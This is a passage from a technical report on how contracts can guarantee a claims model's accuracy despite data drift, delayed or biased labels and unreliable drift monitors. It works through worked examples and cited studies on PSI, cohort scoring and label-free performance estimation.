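(0.70 − 0.85) × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85) + (0.30 − 0.15) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 0.029 + 0.104 = 0.133.

This PSI is below 0.2, so there is no alarm, although accuracy has fallen to 92.6%. A classifier given only each claim's type would reach an AUC of 0.575, which is also below the 0.6 threshold that some monitors use. Complex claims would have to reach about 34% of the total before PSI passed 0.2, and by then accuracy would be 91.9%. The guarantee fails much earlier, at 16.7% complex claims, where PSI is only about 0.002.

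The custom of 0.2 takes no account of how many cases are in the windows. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, writes that the customary PSI bands have no justification in statistical theory. Ba uses a calibration by Yurdakul and Naranjo instead. With n cases in one window, m in the other and r categories, the quantity

(n × m ÷ (n + m)) × PSI

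follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed and the samples are large. For two windows of 20,000 claims the multiplier is 10,000, so the fleet month scores about 1,330. With two categories, anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this test detects the arrival of the fleets easily.

But the calibrated test would also raise an alarm if complex claims rose from 15% to 15.8%, even though accuracy would still be 95.2%. With large samples, almost any real change is statistically significant. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. Few bankers would care about that change, but with 100,000 customers in each window, a KS test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable.

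Small samples cause the opposite problem, because chance alone can push PSI over a fixed line. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from an unchanged set of census records with 14 features. With a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days when the batches held 50 records, on about 12 days at 150 records, on fewer than two at 200, and on practically none from 300 upwards. The calibration explains the result at 50 records, where PSI with ten bands averages about 0.18 when nothing has changed, so at least one of 14 features will almost always exceed 0.2. The claims vendor receives about 100 complex claims a day at the signing mix. A daily PSI monitor on those claims alone would probably be useless, but a monthly one would have plenty of data.

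### A loud alarm with no loss of accuracy

Suppose the insurer launches a phone app, and the share of claims that customers file through it rises from 10% to 60%. The PSI for the filing channel is 1.30, more than six times the alarm level. If the customers and their claims are otherwise the same, and the model doesn't use the channel, accuracy stays at 95.3%.

PSI can trigger an alarm even when accuracy improves. If complex claims fell from 15% of the total to 1%, PSI would be 0.40 and accuracy would rise to 97.8%. PSI measures how far the shares have moved, regardless of how accurate the model is on each category.

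The choice of categories matters as much as the threshold. If the parties record fleet claims as a separate category, its share at signing is zero, so the formula divides by zero and PSI becomes infinite with the first fleet claim. If they record only "simple" and "complex" claims, PSI for the same month is 0.133. Software usually avoids the infinity by replacing the zero with a small number or merging categories, and the result then depends on that choice too. Ba recommends a related distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite when a category is empty. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a very small category, even if it isn't empty, can dominate the PSI total and trigger a false alarm.

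Mougan and colleagues suggest training the classifier on the model's explanations, which list how much each input contributed to each prediction, instead of the raw inputs. An input that the model ignores contributes nothing, so a change in the filing channel would not raise a false alarm. The method still doesn't measure accuracy, because a model can start using its inputs differently and be right just as often.

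### Why concept drift can leave no trace in the inputs

Concept drift, such as the insurer's new rule on water damage in empty houses, is harder to detect. Suppose the rule doesn't change which claims customers file, so P(X), the distribution of claim files, is the same in July as in June. An input monitor computes its alarm only from the files, so it is no more likely to raise an alarm in July than in June, even though accuracy has dropped from 95.3% to about 91.7%. More data or a better distance measure would not help.

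Monitoring the model's outputs doesn't solve this problem. An unchanged model calculates its answers and confidence scores from the claim file, so they look the same in both months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) discusses two proposed solutions. One tracks how many cases fall close to the model's decision boundary, and the other tracks how often two models disagree. Both depend on the drift changing the models' outputs, which it can't do if P(X) is exactly constant and the models are fixed.

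Real rule changes often leave some trace in the inputs. Customers may hear that the insurer no longer pays for water damage in empty houses and stop claiming for it. But the size of that trace depends on how customers react, not on how many answers the new rule reverses.

For example, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) generated data in which the link between one input and the outcome weakened over 20 steps while the inputs kept their distribution. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but KS tests and the Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed within their limits at every step for the two variables involved. Checks on all 22 inputs produced occasional alerts, but these also appeared before any drift and were unrelated to its size.

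Solozobov ran a larger test on 590,540 online purchases from a public fraud-detection dataset, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov split the 182 days of data into 30-day windows, one for reference and five for monitoring. The monitors tracked the model's scores, 52 of its input features and its uncertainty. Solozobov then injected three kinds of change, each growing stronger from window to window. The table gives the model's last-window F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Without any injected change, that score was 0.142.

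| Injected change | Windows in which the monitors detected it | F1 in the last window |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: random noise in three features | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Mixed: noise, and 3% to 30% of labels flipped | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Concept drift: fraud relabelled as legitimate, features untouched | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The monitors detected the least damaging change every time but never the most damaging one. In the first window with added noise, the feature monitor was already at its maximum alarm level, although F1 was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. A contract that treated that alarm as a breach would have penalised a model that was performing as well as before.

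The perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the combined monitoring score was more than 0.05 below the score for the same window without the change, but a vendor has no unchanged window to compare with. The study also used only one dataset, a deliberately simple model and artificial changes. The concept-drift test reduced fraud from 3.6% of purchases in the first window to 0.2% in the last, so it didn't test concept drift alone. Solozobov built three of seven planned types of monitor, and some of the others, such as early customer complaints, might have detected the concept drift because they draw on partial outcomes.

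The study also simulates blind periods of 30 to 180 days, during which outputs are in use but their labels are not yet known. Solozobov scores the evidence about the model from 0 to 1 and treats anything below 0.5 as insufficient for oversight. Without drift, the score is 0.51 after 30 days, 0.42 after 60 and 0.04 after 180. With concept drift, it is 0.42, 0.24 and 0.01. These scores depend largely on decay rates that Solozobov chose, such as evidence losing about 2% of its freshness a day, so they illustrate the problem rather than measure it. The practical advice to check real outcomes at regular intervals, whatever the monitors show, is more solid.

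Few organisations seem to monitor concept drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioner writing, found only two sources that reported doing so, although monitoring input features and predictions was common.

### A changed population or a broken pipeline

An alarm also doesn't show why the inputs changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit score that uses the number of recent enquiries about a customer. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody, every customer's count goes up by one, although nobody has become a worse risk. No stability index can distinguish this from a real change in the customers.

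The cause of a change in the inputs matters to a contract because different parties may be responsible. Suppose an insurer's claims model suddenly receives more files that mention injured passengers. The insurer may have started to cover fleets, or a failed database link may be filling the "injured" field with a default value, so that some cracked windscreens look like serious crashes. The input statistics could be the same in both cases.

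*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that assuming the wrong cause of a change in inputs can make estimates of a model's performance much less accurate. In its example, a music streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because a failed database lookup replaces their listening counts with zero. The paper tests two existing methods of estimating a model's F1 without new labels. One assumes that the population changed, and its average error was 0.01 when people listened less and 0.16 when the lookup failed. The other assumes that only the recording changed, and its average error was 0.41 when people listened less and 0.05 when the lookup failed.

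Their own method represents both causes and starts from old cases with known labels:

1. Keep records of the data pipeline, such as whether each lookup succeeded, how old each stored figure was, and which software version computed it. Compare the recent records with the old ones to find faults.
2. Reproduce each fault on the old cases. If a field is now missing from half the recent cases, blank it out in half the old ones and fill the gap as the live system does.
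3. Reweight the old cases to match the recent population, using only data that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and score it against the known labels. The result is an estimate of current performance.
5. Repeat the calculation with one fault undone. The difference is the gain to expect from repairing it.

The team tested the method on twelve benchmark datasets and on three further cases, covering subscriber churn, loan default and trip duration. They injected faults into data whose population also differed from the reference. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for faults that caused missing fields.

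| Changes the estimate allows for | Twelve benchmarks | Churn | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Population only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Pipeline fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Allowing for both gave the lowest error in most comparisons, but for loan default with missing fields, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate of F1. An error of 1.5 to 3 points is also large for a vendor that exceeds its promise by 0.3 points.

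The fifth step might be more useful in a contract, because it lets the parties split a loss. Suppose accuracy in the fleet month is 90.6%, and repairing the failed link would bring it back to 92.6%. The party that runs the link is responsible for 2.0 points, and the remaining 2.7 points of the fall from 95.3% come from the fleets. Truong and Nguyen's monitoring system, by contrast, attributed the whole failure to the customer whenever poor data had caused a drop. The size of a fault also doesn't reliably indicate its effect. In one week of a simulated twelve-week run by Leest and colleagues, a failed lookup affected a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting a change in how the system recorded payment types would have gained the most.

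The method needs favourable conditions. The team injected the faults themselves and, in the main tests, assumed the analyst had identified all of them correctly. When they left some of four simultaneous faults unidentified, the errors grew. They did not test what happens if the analyst blames the wrong fault. The method also assumes that cases that match on the unaffected data still have the same outcomes as before, so it would miss the new water-damage rule. In the twelve-week run it missed a sharp fall in the eighth week, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the team could not establish. The calculation also depends on pipeline records, and nobody can do it later unless the contract requires both parties to keep those records from the first day and share them.

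### No detector wins on every kind of drift

A buyer might want the contract to specify the best detector. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detection methods on seven real datasets with four kinds of injected change. The table shows the average rank of four methods when the change was sudden, where 1 is the best.

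| Detector | Needs labels | High values of one feature disappear | Features swap places | One outcome becomes rarer | One outcome gets a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Yes | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | Yes | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| ABCD(X) | No | 12.7 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| STUDD | No | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 9.6 |

ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, performed best on every dataset when features swapped places, as they might after a software fault. It was close to the worst when an outcome got a new label, as in the water-damage case. It also did badly when high values of a feature disappeared, although that is purely a change in the inputs. SEED and STEPD were the most consistent, but they track the model's errors, and the benchmark supplied the correct label immediately after every prediction. An insurer that waits months for labels can't use them this way.

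Other comparisons had similar results. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, tested seven label-free detectors on eleven real data streams and recommended three of them, depending on which measure of success the user prefers. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, studied ten detectors that track a model's errors and found that slow changes were generally harder to detect than sudden ones. Results also depended on the monitored model. On one data stream, a detector called DDM scored best of three when it monitored one kind of model and worst when it monitored another. In Singh's tests, a distance called MMD almost never raised a false alarm, but it also almost never detected the real changes.

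### What an alarm can fairly trigger

An alarm is poor proof of breach because a vendor can be in breach without triggering one, or trigger one while meeting its promise. Making alarms the test of breach would also give the party that sets up the monitor a reason to manipulate it. That party can suppress alarms with wide categories and a high threshold, or produce more of them with small batches and many features. With 14 independent features and a 5% test on each, at least one false alarm would occur in about half of all periods. Stricter tests reduce false alarms but miss more real changes.

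Using the alarm to excuse the vendor would be just as bad. With 20,000 claims a month, a rise in complex claims from 15% to 15.8% would be enough to trigger a clause that suspends the guarantee whenever there is "statistically significant drift". The guarantee might then hardly ever apply.

An alarm works better as a reason to investigate, and a sensible contract could attach three consequences to it. The party that sees the alarm must give notice within a few days, with the figures behind it. The parties must then label an extra random sample of recent claims, on a schedule and at a cost agreed in advance. If the sample suggests a problem, they hold a joint review, using the pipeline records to help determine whether the cause is the insurer's new business, a data fault or the model. None of these steps presumes fault, so neither side has much reason to tamper with the monitor.

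Automatic retraining is a riskier response to an alarm. In tests reported in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026), more correct alarms went with higher model error in 12 of 29 combinations of detector, model and data, and with lower error in only two. This is a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that a model that starts afresh after each alarm loses much of what it had learned.

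The parties can also tie the alarm to the guarantee. For the claims vendor, the share of complex claims is far more informative than a PSI of 0.2, because the parties know that the guarantee fails at 16.7%. They could require notice when the share passes 16%. In a month of 20,000 claims, chance moves the share by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so false alarms would be rare. This alarm can detect only changes that the parties thought to record.

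For concept drift, the insurer's knowledge is a better signal than any monitor. The insurer wrote the water-damage rule and knew when it would start, so a duty to announce such changes would be easy to meet. To detect changes that nobody announces, the parties need to label a fixed random sample every month, including months without an alarm.

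## Outcomes that arrive late, or never

A monthly sample of claims only helps once somebody knows the right answer, or label, for each claim in it. A contract needs different terms for each of four problems with labels. The label may arrive late. It may never arrive, because the model's decision kept anyone from finding out the right answer. The decision may change the outcome, so that the label no longer describes the case the model judged. The label may also be wrong.

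### Labels that arrive late

Label delay is the time between an output and the arrival of its label, and it ranges from hours to years depending on the field. A prediction that a flight will be late gets its label when the plane lands. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses US flight records in which this took 132 minutes on average. Cardholders report fraud after days or weeks, according to Solozobov, and payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay for fraud at 30 to 180 days. Loan defaults appear months after the decision, insurance claims take months to years, and some clinical outcomes take years.

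Delay is more than an inconvenience because labels don't arrive in random order. Easy cases tend to finish first. For example, 30 days after the model's decisions, the insurer might have settled 80% of simple claims and 20% of complex ones.

| Type | Claims | Settled after 30 days | Model right on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 17,000 | 13,600 | 13,328 |
| Complex | 3,000 | 600 | 480 |
| All | 20,000 | 14,200 | 13,808 |

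The early figure is 97.2% (13,808 ÷ 14,200), while the true one is 95.3%. Complex claims, where the model is weakest, make up 15% of the month's claims but only 4% of the settled ones, so most of them are missing from the early calculation.

The error is larger when accuracy matters most. In the fleet month, when 30% of claims are complex, the same arithmetic gives an early figure of 96.3%, while true accuracy is 92.6%. The early figure would not fall below 95% until complex claims reached about 44% of the total, when true accuracy would be 90%.

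The parties can correct part of this, because they know each claim's type at once. If they weight the early accuracy on each type by its share of all claims, they get 95.3% again. But easy cases probably settle first within each type too. If the model is right on 90% of the complex claims that settle within 30 days and on 77.5% of the rest, its accuracy on complex claims is still 80%, but the reweighted early figure is 96.8%.

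Counting a decision as correct because no problem has been reported yet can also overstate accuracy. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), which predicts whether people who see an advertisement will go on to buy, counts someone as not buying only after the full time window has passed. An insurer needs to wait in the same way before counting a paid claim as correct, because a padded bill may take a year to come to light, whereas adjusters spot a needless referral quickly. In the month when the model misses 400 claims that needed examining and refers 540 needlessly, suppose only 40 of the 400 have surfaced after 30 days. If the contract treated every paid claim as correct until someone found a problem, the accuracy measured then would be 97.1%, because the other 360 misses would count as correct.

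The distortion from delayed labels also depends on the metric. Prati and de Faria simulated a fraud stream in which frauds took 60 time steps to confirm and legitimate payments took 5. In one run, recall on the arrived labels was 0.859, while true recall was 0.711. Over 200 runs of a similar credit stream, however, the average error was only 0.003. Recall uses only the fraud cases, so a delay that is the same for all frauds doesn't bias it much. But the error varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.066, so a single early reading could be far off in either direction.

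### How long a detector waits

Detectors that need labels must wait for outcomes to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* found that input monitors failed to track a weakening link between one input and the outcome. It also tested a detector that fired when the model's precision fell more than five points below its starting level. The simulation assumed 300 cases a day and 20 drift steps of 500 cases each, about 33 days in all.

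| Label delay | Detector first fired |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | Step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | Not within the 20 steps |
| One year | Not within the 20 steps |

The two failures happened partly because the simulation ended before the evidence arrived. The evidence from step 6 would have arrived around day 40 with a month's delay, and just over a year in with a year's delay. That is still a long time to use a model whose precision had fallen from 78% to about 69%. The detector was also noisy. Even with instant labels, it fired at step 6 and then did not fire for three steps, because with only 500 cases, chance can move precision by several points. The cases came from a simulator fitted to a survey on mental health at work, so the pattern applies to other settings better than the dates do.

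### Labels that the decision prevents

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a shop that declines a payment never learns whether it was fraudulent. The insurer instead lacks labels for the claims it pays, because adjusters examine the claims that the model refers to them and usually nobody checks the rest. In the month above, adjusters see 2,140 referred claims, find 1,600 that needed examining and 540 that didn't, and never see the 400 that the model missed, so the model's recall measured on those labels alone is 100%.

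Labels can be scarce even after a known attack. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes an incident for which only about 10% of labels were available.

Prati and de Faria measured the resulting bias on 284,807 real card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. To simulate a company blocking payments, they hid the outcomes of a random 90% of those their model flagged. Recall on the visible labels was about 43 points too low, because most of the frauds the model had caught were hidden. The direction of the bias depends on which decision hides the label. The insurer's figure is biased the other way because its hidden claims are the missed ones.

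Auditing a random 10% of flagged payments was enough to fix the problem. The researchers counted each audited payment ten times, since it represented ten flagged ones, and the average error in recall fell below one point. On a second dataset, of network attacks, the same weighting cut an error of about 24 points to almost zero.

The insurer could do this by sending a random 5% of paid claims to an adjuster. That is 893 claims, among which the adjuster should find about 20 errors. Each represents 20 errors among all paid claims, which gives an estimate of 400 missed claims and a recall of 80%. But the sample could easily contain 11 errors or 29 by chance, so one month's estimate of recall could range from about 73% to 88%.

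The sample must be random. Prati and de Faria also simulated auditors who checked 30% of the flagged cases that were truly bad and 5% of the others. An analyst who assumed the checks were random overestimated recall by 23 points. Auditors who pick files that look suspicious to them would cause the same kind of error.

### Outcomes that the decision changes

Sometimes a label arrives on time but records an outcome that the decision changed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case in which a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die learned that asthma lowers the risk. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care brought their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital scored "high risk" warnings by whether the patient died, warnings that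 led to life-saving care would count as false alarms.

An insurer can run into this too. Suppose that in 15% of the 1,600 correct referrals, the garage withdraws the padded charge when the adjuster calls. Those 240 files close with an honest bill, and a careless scorer would record them as needless referrals. Errors would rise from 940 to 1,180, accuracy would fall to 94.1%, and the vendor would owe a credit because its correct referrals had led garages to withdraw the charges.

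The insurer can avoid this by having the adjuster record a verdict on the file as it stood when the model received it, before contacting anyone. A hospital can't do the same, because nobody can record what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, so it can only compare groups of patients.

### Labels that are wrong

People who supply labels make mistakes and disagree. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten test sets widely used to compare models. That is about eleven times the claims vendor's margin of 0.3 points.

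If the parties know how often their reviewers err, they can correct for it. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to the claims vendor, it uses four quantities:

- A, the model's true accuracy
- q, the share of the model's answers that reviewers accept
- Se, the chance that a reviewer accepts a correct answer
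- Sp, the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong answer

Reviewers accept most correct answers and a few wrong ones, so

q = Se × A + (1 − Sp) × (1 − A),

and solving for A gives

A = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose reviewers accept 97% of correct answers and reject 90% of wrong ones. If the model is 95.3% accurate, they will accept about 92.9% of its answers, which looks like a clear breach of the guarantee. Correcting for the reviewers' errors gives (0.929 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.829 ÷ 0.87 = 95.3%.

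The result depends heavily on the reviewers' error rates. If they actually accept 98% of correct answers, the same 92.9% implies a true accuracy of 94.2%, and the vendor is in breach. The parties can estimate these rates by having reviewers judge old claims with undisputed final outcomes, without telling them the outcomes. But reviewers who are reliable on private claims may be worse on fleet crashes. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) note in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* that applying such rates to a new population requires extra assumptions when labels are biased. When the margin is only 0.3 points, the parties would do better to pay for more careful labels than to rely on the formula.

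### Waiting for mature labels or acting on fresh ones

Waiting longer for outcomes gives more accurate labels, but they describe an older period. Advertisers have studied this trade-off because they retrain their models constantly. *MTL-MHOL* divides the waiting time into shorter windows and lets the model learn from each one as soon as it closes. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) extends the problem from predicting whether someone buys to predicting how much they spend.

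Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, shows that waiting a moderate time before using labels can work best when the time for collecting data is fixed. In a simulation, early labels were often wrong and became more reliable with age, but a longer wait left fewer cases old enough to use. Models trained on immediate labels had an error rate 6.8 percentage points higher than the best possible model of their kind. After a wait of six time units the excess was close to zero, and with longer waits it rose again. In a log of about 16 million advertising clicks with delays of up to 30 days, knowing who had bought within 12 hours gave about 45% of the information about who would eventually buy, and waiting the full 30 days gave nearly all of it. Longer waits only helped in this test, but every label in the log had already arrived, so the test could not show the harm from having fewer usable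 cases.

Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that old labels alone cannot guarantee anything about current accuracy. Two cases can have identical inputs, scores and matured labels even though every recent decision is right in one and wrong in the other. No calculation on the available data can tell them apart, so any statement about current accuracy needs an assumption about how fast accuracy can change.

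Deng makes that assumption explicit by adding an allowance to the measured error rate:

allowance = largest plausible change per period × average age of the labels.

Suppose the claims parties agree that the error rate could rise by up to 0.1 points a month, and that labels take six months to mature. The newest month with complete labels is then six months old and needs an allowance of 0.6 points, twice the vendor's margin. Even if the vendor measured 95.3% with no sampling error, it couldn't show that accuracy is above 95% today. Pooling three months of labels would reduce sampling error but raise the average age to seven months and the allowance to 0.7 points.

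In Deng's tests on public fraud data, the allowance for change over time greatly reduced automation. The system approved payments automatically only where the measured fraud rate plus the allowance stayed under a limit, and sent the rest to staff. On one set of online purchases with a 2% limit, it handled 84.4% of cases automatically when Deng assumed no change over time, and 5.4% when the fraud rate among approved payments could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day. Deng simulated the delays and the audits. Choosing the right allowance also takes judgement, because the data can't determine it.

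An accuracy guarantee can largely avoid the problem of late outcomes, because it doesn't have to certify how accurate the system is now. The vendor can promise that 95% of its March decisions will turn out to be correct, and the parties can check once the March labels arrive.

### Scoring by decision date and settling later

The contract should therefore group claims into cohorts by the date of the model's decision. Grouping them by the date the label arrives mixes decisions from different months. Suppose fleets arrive in March and every claim settles either in the month of its decision or in the next one, in the proportions above. The labels that arrive in March cover the quick March claims and the slow February ones. Accuracy on them is 94.4%, while accuracy is 95.3% on all February claims and 92.6% on all March claims.

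Each cohort also needs a maturity age, after which its result becomes final. The parties can base it on past settlements, for example the age by which the insurer has usually settled 95% of complex claims. If that is 180 days, about 150 complex claims in a normal month will still be open, and they could move the result by up to 0.75 points. Dropping them would be risky, partly because the insurer controls when claims close and could leave open the ones the model got right. It is safer to have agreed reviewers decide every claim still open at 180 days.

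Cohorts are useful before they mature if the parties compare them at the same age. At 30 days, the February cohort is at 97.2% and the March cohort is at 96.3%. Both are above 95%, but the drop is several times what chance would produce with more than 12,000 settled claims. It should therefore trigger a review, five months before the final result.

The parties may still want an early provisional credit, which they correct when the cohort matures. The provisional figure should allow for the usual gap between early and final results. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues at Meta estimate that gap from past periods, subtract its average from the early figure, and widen the margin of error to reflect how much the gap has varied. Suppose the insurer's early figure has exceeded the final one by 1.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points beyond ordinary sampling error. An early 97.2%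 then becomes 95.3%, give or take about 0.8 points.

The method fails in a month unlike the earlier ones. In March it would adjust 96.3% to 94.4%, give or take 0.9 points, but the true figure is 92.6%, because slow claims had become more common and the gap had grown to 3.7 points. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee the right answer if the gap can change arbitrarily, and they aim for intervals that are right on average across periods. The insurer could copy the check they suggest by treating each past month in turn as the unknown one and seeing how the method would have done. A provisional figure is good enough for a reversible payment, but not for ending the contract.

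Late settlement also means the last six cohorts mature after the contract ends. A service credit is worthless to a customer with no future fees to reduce, so the contract should require any credit owed at that point to be paid in cash.

### Labels the parties create themselves

A contract can also require agreed reviewers to label a random sample of cases within, say, two weeks, which produces labels that would otherwise come late or not at all. Software should draw the sample at the moment of decision, and reviewers should not see the model's answer, since it might sway them. Gaikwad finds that paying for early labels on the most informative cases trains a better model than paying for labels on random cases. But the parties can't treat those cases as representative, so the sample that decides whether the vendor is in breach should stay random.

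The sample size is a trade-off, because audits take up the staff time that the model is supposed to save. On Deng's online purchases with a three-day label delay, auditing 5% of cases left 27.0% of all cases needing human review. Auditing 10% reduced that share to 23.2%, because the system had better evidence and could approve more payments by itself. The share rose to 29.5% at an audit rate of 20% and to 37.6% at 30%.

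The other term sets aside a small random share of cases to be decided without the model. A payment company could let through 2% of the payments its model would decline and see which ones customers dispute. It would lose money on the frauds but learn how many good customers it turns away. Insurers could pay a few referred claims without an adjuster's call.

Elsewhere this may be unsafe or unlawful. A hospital can't withhold treatment to find out whether a warning was right, and a lender that approved random applicants could break rules on affordable lending. The most they can usually do is let staff decide a random share of cases without seeing the model's output. Even that becomes hard to defend once there is good evidence that the model helps.

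### Deadlines that expire before the evidence exists

Standard SLAs often give the customer only a short time to file a claim. Google's 30-day limit works for uptime because the error log is complete on the day of the outage. The same limit would make an accuracy guarantee almost unenforceable when outcomes arrive after the deadline.

In March the model makes 1,480 errors, and the guarantee allows 1,000. Thirty days after the decisions, the insurer has settled 11,200 simple claims and 1,200 complex ones. It can identify 224 errors among the simple claims and 240 among the complex ones, 464 in total. It can't yet prove a breach, and the model's 96.3% accuracy on the settled claims suggests that there wasn't one. By the time the insurer can identify the other 1,016 errors, its right to claim under the guarantee has lapsed.

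The deadline should instead run from when the cohort matures, for example ending 30 days after the insurer receives the final 180-day result. Both parties must then keep the claim files, the model's answers and the version of the model that produced them for at least 210 days, and longer if there is a dispute. If the vendor deletes its logs after 90 days, the insurer can meet the deadline and still have no evidence.

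## Estimating accuracy before outcomes are known

If a cohort matures after 180 days, the insurer learns the final accuracy of its March decisions in September. Until then, during the blind period, a performance estimate can partly fill the gap. This is an estimate of current accuracy computed with few or no labels. Unlike a drift alarm, it is in the same unit as the guarantee, and the parties can recompute it every week. Most estimates aren't good enough to use for determining whether the vendor has kept its promise, for reasons that depend on how they work.

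### Carrying old results over to the new mix

Importance weighting needs old cases with labels and recent cases without them. The analyst gives each old case a weight, the density ratio

w(x) = p_recent(x) ÷ p_old(x),

which measures how much more common cases like x have become. The estimate is the weighted share of old cases that the model got right. The reweighting clause discussed earlier takes current results back to the signing mix. Importance weighting takes old results forward to the current mix, so it needs no current labels.

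In the test set of 2,000 claims, the model got 1,666 of the 1,700 simple claims right and 240 of the 300 complex ones. In the fleet month each complex claim gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 2, and each simple claim gets 0.70 ÷ 0.85 = 0.824. The estimate is

(1,666 × 0.824 + 240 × 2) ÷ 2,000 = 92.6%,

which is the true figure.

With two types of claim, the analyst can read the ratio from the shares. With dozens of input features, the usual approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from recent ones, as some drift monitors do. If h(x) is the classifier's probability that case x is recent, then

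w(x) = (number of old cases ÷ number of recent cases) × h(x) ÷ (1 − h(x)).

The test set has 300 complex claims and the fleet month has 6,000, so a good classifier gives a complex claim a 95.2% chance of being recent. The odds are 20 to 1, and multiplying 20 by 2,000 ÷ 20,000 gives 2 again.

The method assumes that the right answer for any given input has stayed the same and that every kind of recent case appeared among the old ones. If the insurer starts covering boats, p_old is zero for a boat claim and the weight is undefined. Even when both assumptions hold, a bigger shift makes the estimate less precise. The 300 complex claims now determine 30% of the result instead of 15%, which widens the margin of error from about ±0.9 points to about ±1.4.

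### Averaging the model's own confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) uses these probabilities in three steps:

1. Fit a calibration map on old labelled cases. If the model was right on only 90% of the answers it gave with 97% confidence, the map turns 97% into 90%.
2. Apply the map to the probabilities for recent cases.
3. Average the corrected probabilities that each answer is right. The average is the estimated accuracy.

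The analyst can also use the corrected probabilities to estimate other metrics, such as recall. A paid claim with a 4% chance of needing an adjuster counts as 0.04 of a missed claim, and the sum of these fractions is the expected number of misses. In the fleet month, if corrected confidence averages 98% on simple claims and 80% on complex ones, CBPE also estimates accuracy at 92.6%.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) explains that the average score equals the share of correct answers if the score is calibrated to current traffic. A calibration map fitted on older labels may not stay calibrated after the traffic changes. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with a method called PAPE, which fits the map on old cases weighted by the density ratio so that it suits the current mix.

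None of this helps if the right answers change. Suppose the insurer's rules for complex claims change, the model's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 65%, and the files look the same as before. True accuracy is now

0.85 × 98% + 0.15 × 65% = 93.1%,

or 1,390 errors where the promise allows 1,000. The model's probabilities don't change, so CBPE stays near 95.3%. Importance weighting also gives 95.3%, because the mix hasn't moved and every weight is 1. PAPE combines the two and can't do better. As Leest and colleagues point out, it is a common assumption of performance estimation that the link between inputs and outcomes stays fixed.

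### Confidence thresholds and the impossibility argument

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simpler calculation. The analyst sets a confidence threshold so that the number of old answers above it equals the number the model got right. The model got 1,906 of the 2,000 test claims right, so the threshold lies just below its 1,906th most confident answer. The estimated accuracy for a recent month is the share of that month's answers above the threshold. The method does not break errors down by kind, and it assumes that the same threshold still fits after the cases change.

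In tests on image and text datasets, the method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier ones. Its average error was 0.8 points on new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but ranged from about 7 to 18 points on photographs of object varieties missing from the training data. For the claims vendor, the nearest equivalent to those unfamiliar varieties is a model trained on crashes of private vehicles and now used on crashes of fleet vehicles.

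The same paper contains a proof that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Old labelled cases and recent unlabelled ones show how the inputs have changed, but accuracy also depends on the right answers for the new inputs. Without an assumption that determines those answers, the same data are consistent with many levels of accuracy.

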